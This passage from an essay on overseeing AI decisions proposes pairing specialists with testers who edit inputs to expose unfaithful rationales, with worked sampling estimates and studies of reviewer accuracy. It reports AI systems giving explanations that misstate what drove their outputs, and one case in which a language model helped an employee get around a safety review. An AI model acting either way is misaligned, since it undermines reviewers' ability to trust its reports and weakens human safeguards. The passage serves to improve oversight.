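Confidence is also useful only if it is accurate, and a shortcut can make a system confidently wrong. A network that responds to a hospital's metal token may be highly confident about every X-ray from that hospital. Its confidence would be justified while the token still predicted pneumonia, but it would stay just as high after the token stopped doing so.

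### A specialist and a tester

None of these remedies lets a specialist see what influenced an output, but someone else can find out by changing the input. Checking whether an answer is right takes different skills from testing whether the stated reasons affected it, so it makes sense to give the first job to a specialist and the second to a tester.

In the pneumonia case, the radiologist reads the film, records her judgment and accepts or rejects the system's diagnosis. The tester later takes a random sample of the films and runs two altered versions of each through the system. One has the cited shadow erased, and the other keeps the shadow but replaces the metal token with one from a different hospital. If the diagnosis stays the same when the shadow is erased but changes when the token is replaced, the system's rationale was unfaithful.

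The tester still needs help from the radiologist, who knows which scanners, markers and patient groups tend to go together and can therefore suggest what to change. The radiologist can also judge whether an edited film looks real. This matters because flaws in an unrealistic edit can themselves change the AI's answer, and specialists rejected many of the erased images they reviewed for Gurram and colleagues.

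For language models, software can already do much of the testing. The system built by Karvonen and colleagues investigates a model's unexpected behavior with 5 to 15 experiments, which together cost about $1 to $2 in model fees. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behavior recurs, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In one case, a model had helped an employee get around a safety review, and the cause was an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". An expert in safety reviews would have seen that the help was wrong but might never have suspected the instruction.

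Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than the explanations their software generates from them, many of which are probably partly wrong. When reporting results, a tester should likewise give more weight to a finding, such as "the diagnosis changed in 26 of 30 runs when the token changed", than to an interpretation of it, such as "the system relies on the token".

Removing one stated reason may not change the AI's diagnosis, even if that reason influenced it, because other findings can point to the same diagnosis. The tester should therefore remove the stated reasons both separately and together, and also add them to cases that lack them.

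An example shows what sampling can achieve. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 outputs have right answers with unfaithful rationales. A specialist who judges only the answers will accept all 80 if she makes no mistakes. A tester samples 100 of the 1,000 outputs at random and detects half of the unfaithful rationales. The sample contains about 8 of them, so the tester finds about 4:

estimated rate = (4 found ÷ 100 sampled) ÷ 0.5 detected = 8%

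This estimate is rough. With 4 found in 100, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 20%, even if the tester's detection rate is exactly half. The tester can measure the detection rate by planting known shortcuts in some test cases, but finding 10 of 20 would be consistent with a detection rate anywhere between 27% and 73%. False positives would also raise the estimate, nearly doubling it if the tests wrongly flagged 4% of the other 92 outputs.

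Even so, the sample would very probably reveal that the problem exists, since the chance of finding no unfaithful rationales is below 2%. It would leave 76 of the 80 undetected, but the hospital can learn from what the other four have in common. If three of them depend on the metal token, the hospital knows that the system's record there is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere, and it can test the token on every film before extending the system to another site.

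At the Allegheny hotline, a tester who recalculated a random sample of scores from the county's records would have had a good chance of finding the database fault much sooner.

A tester should use random samples to estimate how often rationales are unfaithful, but to find faults should also follow up specialists' suspicions and retest after each software update. The tester should count the results of those targeted tests separately, because including them would make unfaithful rationales look more common than they are. Testing 100 text outputs would cost about $100 to $200 in model fees at Karvonen and colleagues' prices, plus the tester's time. Testing medical images would cost more because someone has to make and inspect realistic edits.

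No trial has compared a specialist working with a tester to a specialist working alone. Changing inputs is a well-supported method, and the argument for separating the two jobs follows from what specialists can't learn by reading explanations. Whether organizations would act on the tester's findings is unknown.

### When specialists are scarce

The strongest practical objection is that many organizations can't find enough specialists to check answers, let alone help a tester. But novices are clearly less accurate. In an experiment by Bond and colleagues that Romeo and Conti review, 30 physicians interpreted electrocardiograms with automated diagnoses. When the diagnosis was wrong, cardiology fellows were right 41.7% of the time and the other physicians 27.4%. The wrong diagnoses had lowered both groups' accuracy from about 85%.

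Teaching novices some of the subject may help. Dikmen and Burns gave students facts about lending to use alongside an AI system's loan evaluations, and the students relied less on its wrong predictions. But the study had only 40 participants, and Han and colleagues found that a short lesson can also make people trust unfaithful explanations that agree with it.

An organization could instead have its specialist review only the cases where a novice and the system disagree. Suppose the system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The novice judges every case without seeing the system's answer, and errs on 38% of the cases the system gets wrong and 20% of the rest. The two then disagree on 62 + 180 = 242 cases, which the specialist reviews. If she accepts 10% of wrong outputs, she catches about 56 of the system's 100 errors, compared with 90 if she reviewed all 1,000 cases.

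She does about a quarter of the work and catches a little over three-fifths as many errors. She never sees the 38 cases in which the novice and the system make the same mistake, and these may be the most deceptive ones. This arrangement is untested, and the numbers could be much worse if novices and the system find the same films difficult. Reviewing a random sample of the cases on which they agree would at least let her estimate how many errors she is missing.

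Adding a second reviewer seems a simpler safeguard. If each reviewer independently accepts 20% of wrong outputs, both will accept only 4%. The AI Act requires two competent people to separately verify any identification by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognizes faces, before anyone acts on it, though the EU or a member state can waive this for policing and border control.

Two reviewers who know about each other may both check less. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong directives. Suppose each reviewer working independently would miss 20% of wrong outputs, so that 4% would get past both. If the second reviewer instead sees the first's approvals and goes along with 80% of them, 16% get through, and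 the review still takes nearly twice as much staff time as using one reviewer.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision solves only part of this. Two radiologists with similar training may find the same rationale persuasive, so their mistakes will overlap even if they never speak. A second specialist also can't see what influenced the system any better than the first can. If the concern is unfaithful explanations and the budget allows one more person, a part-time tester is probably a better choice than a second specialist.
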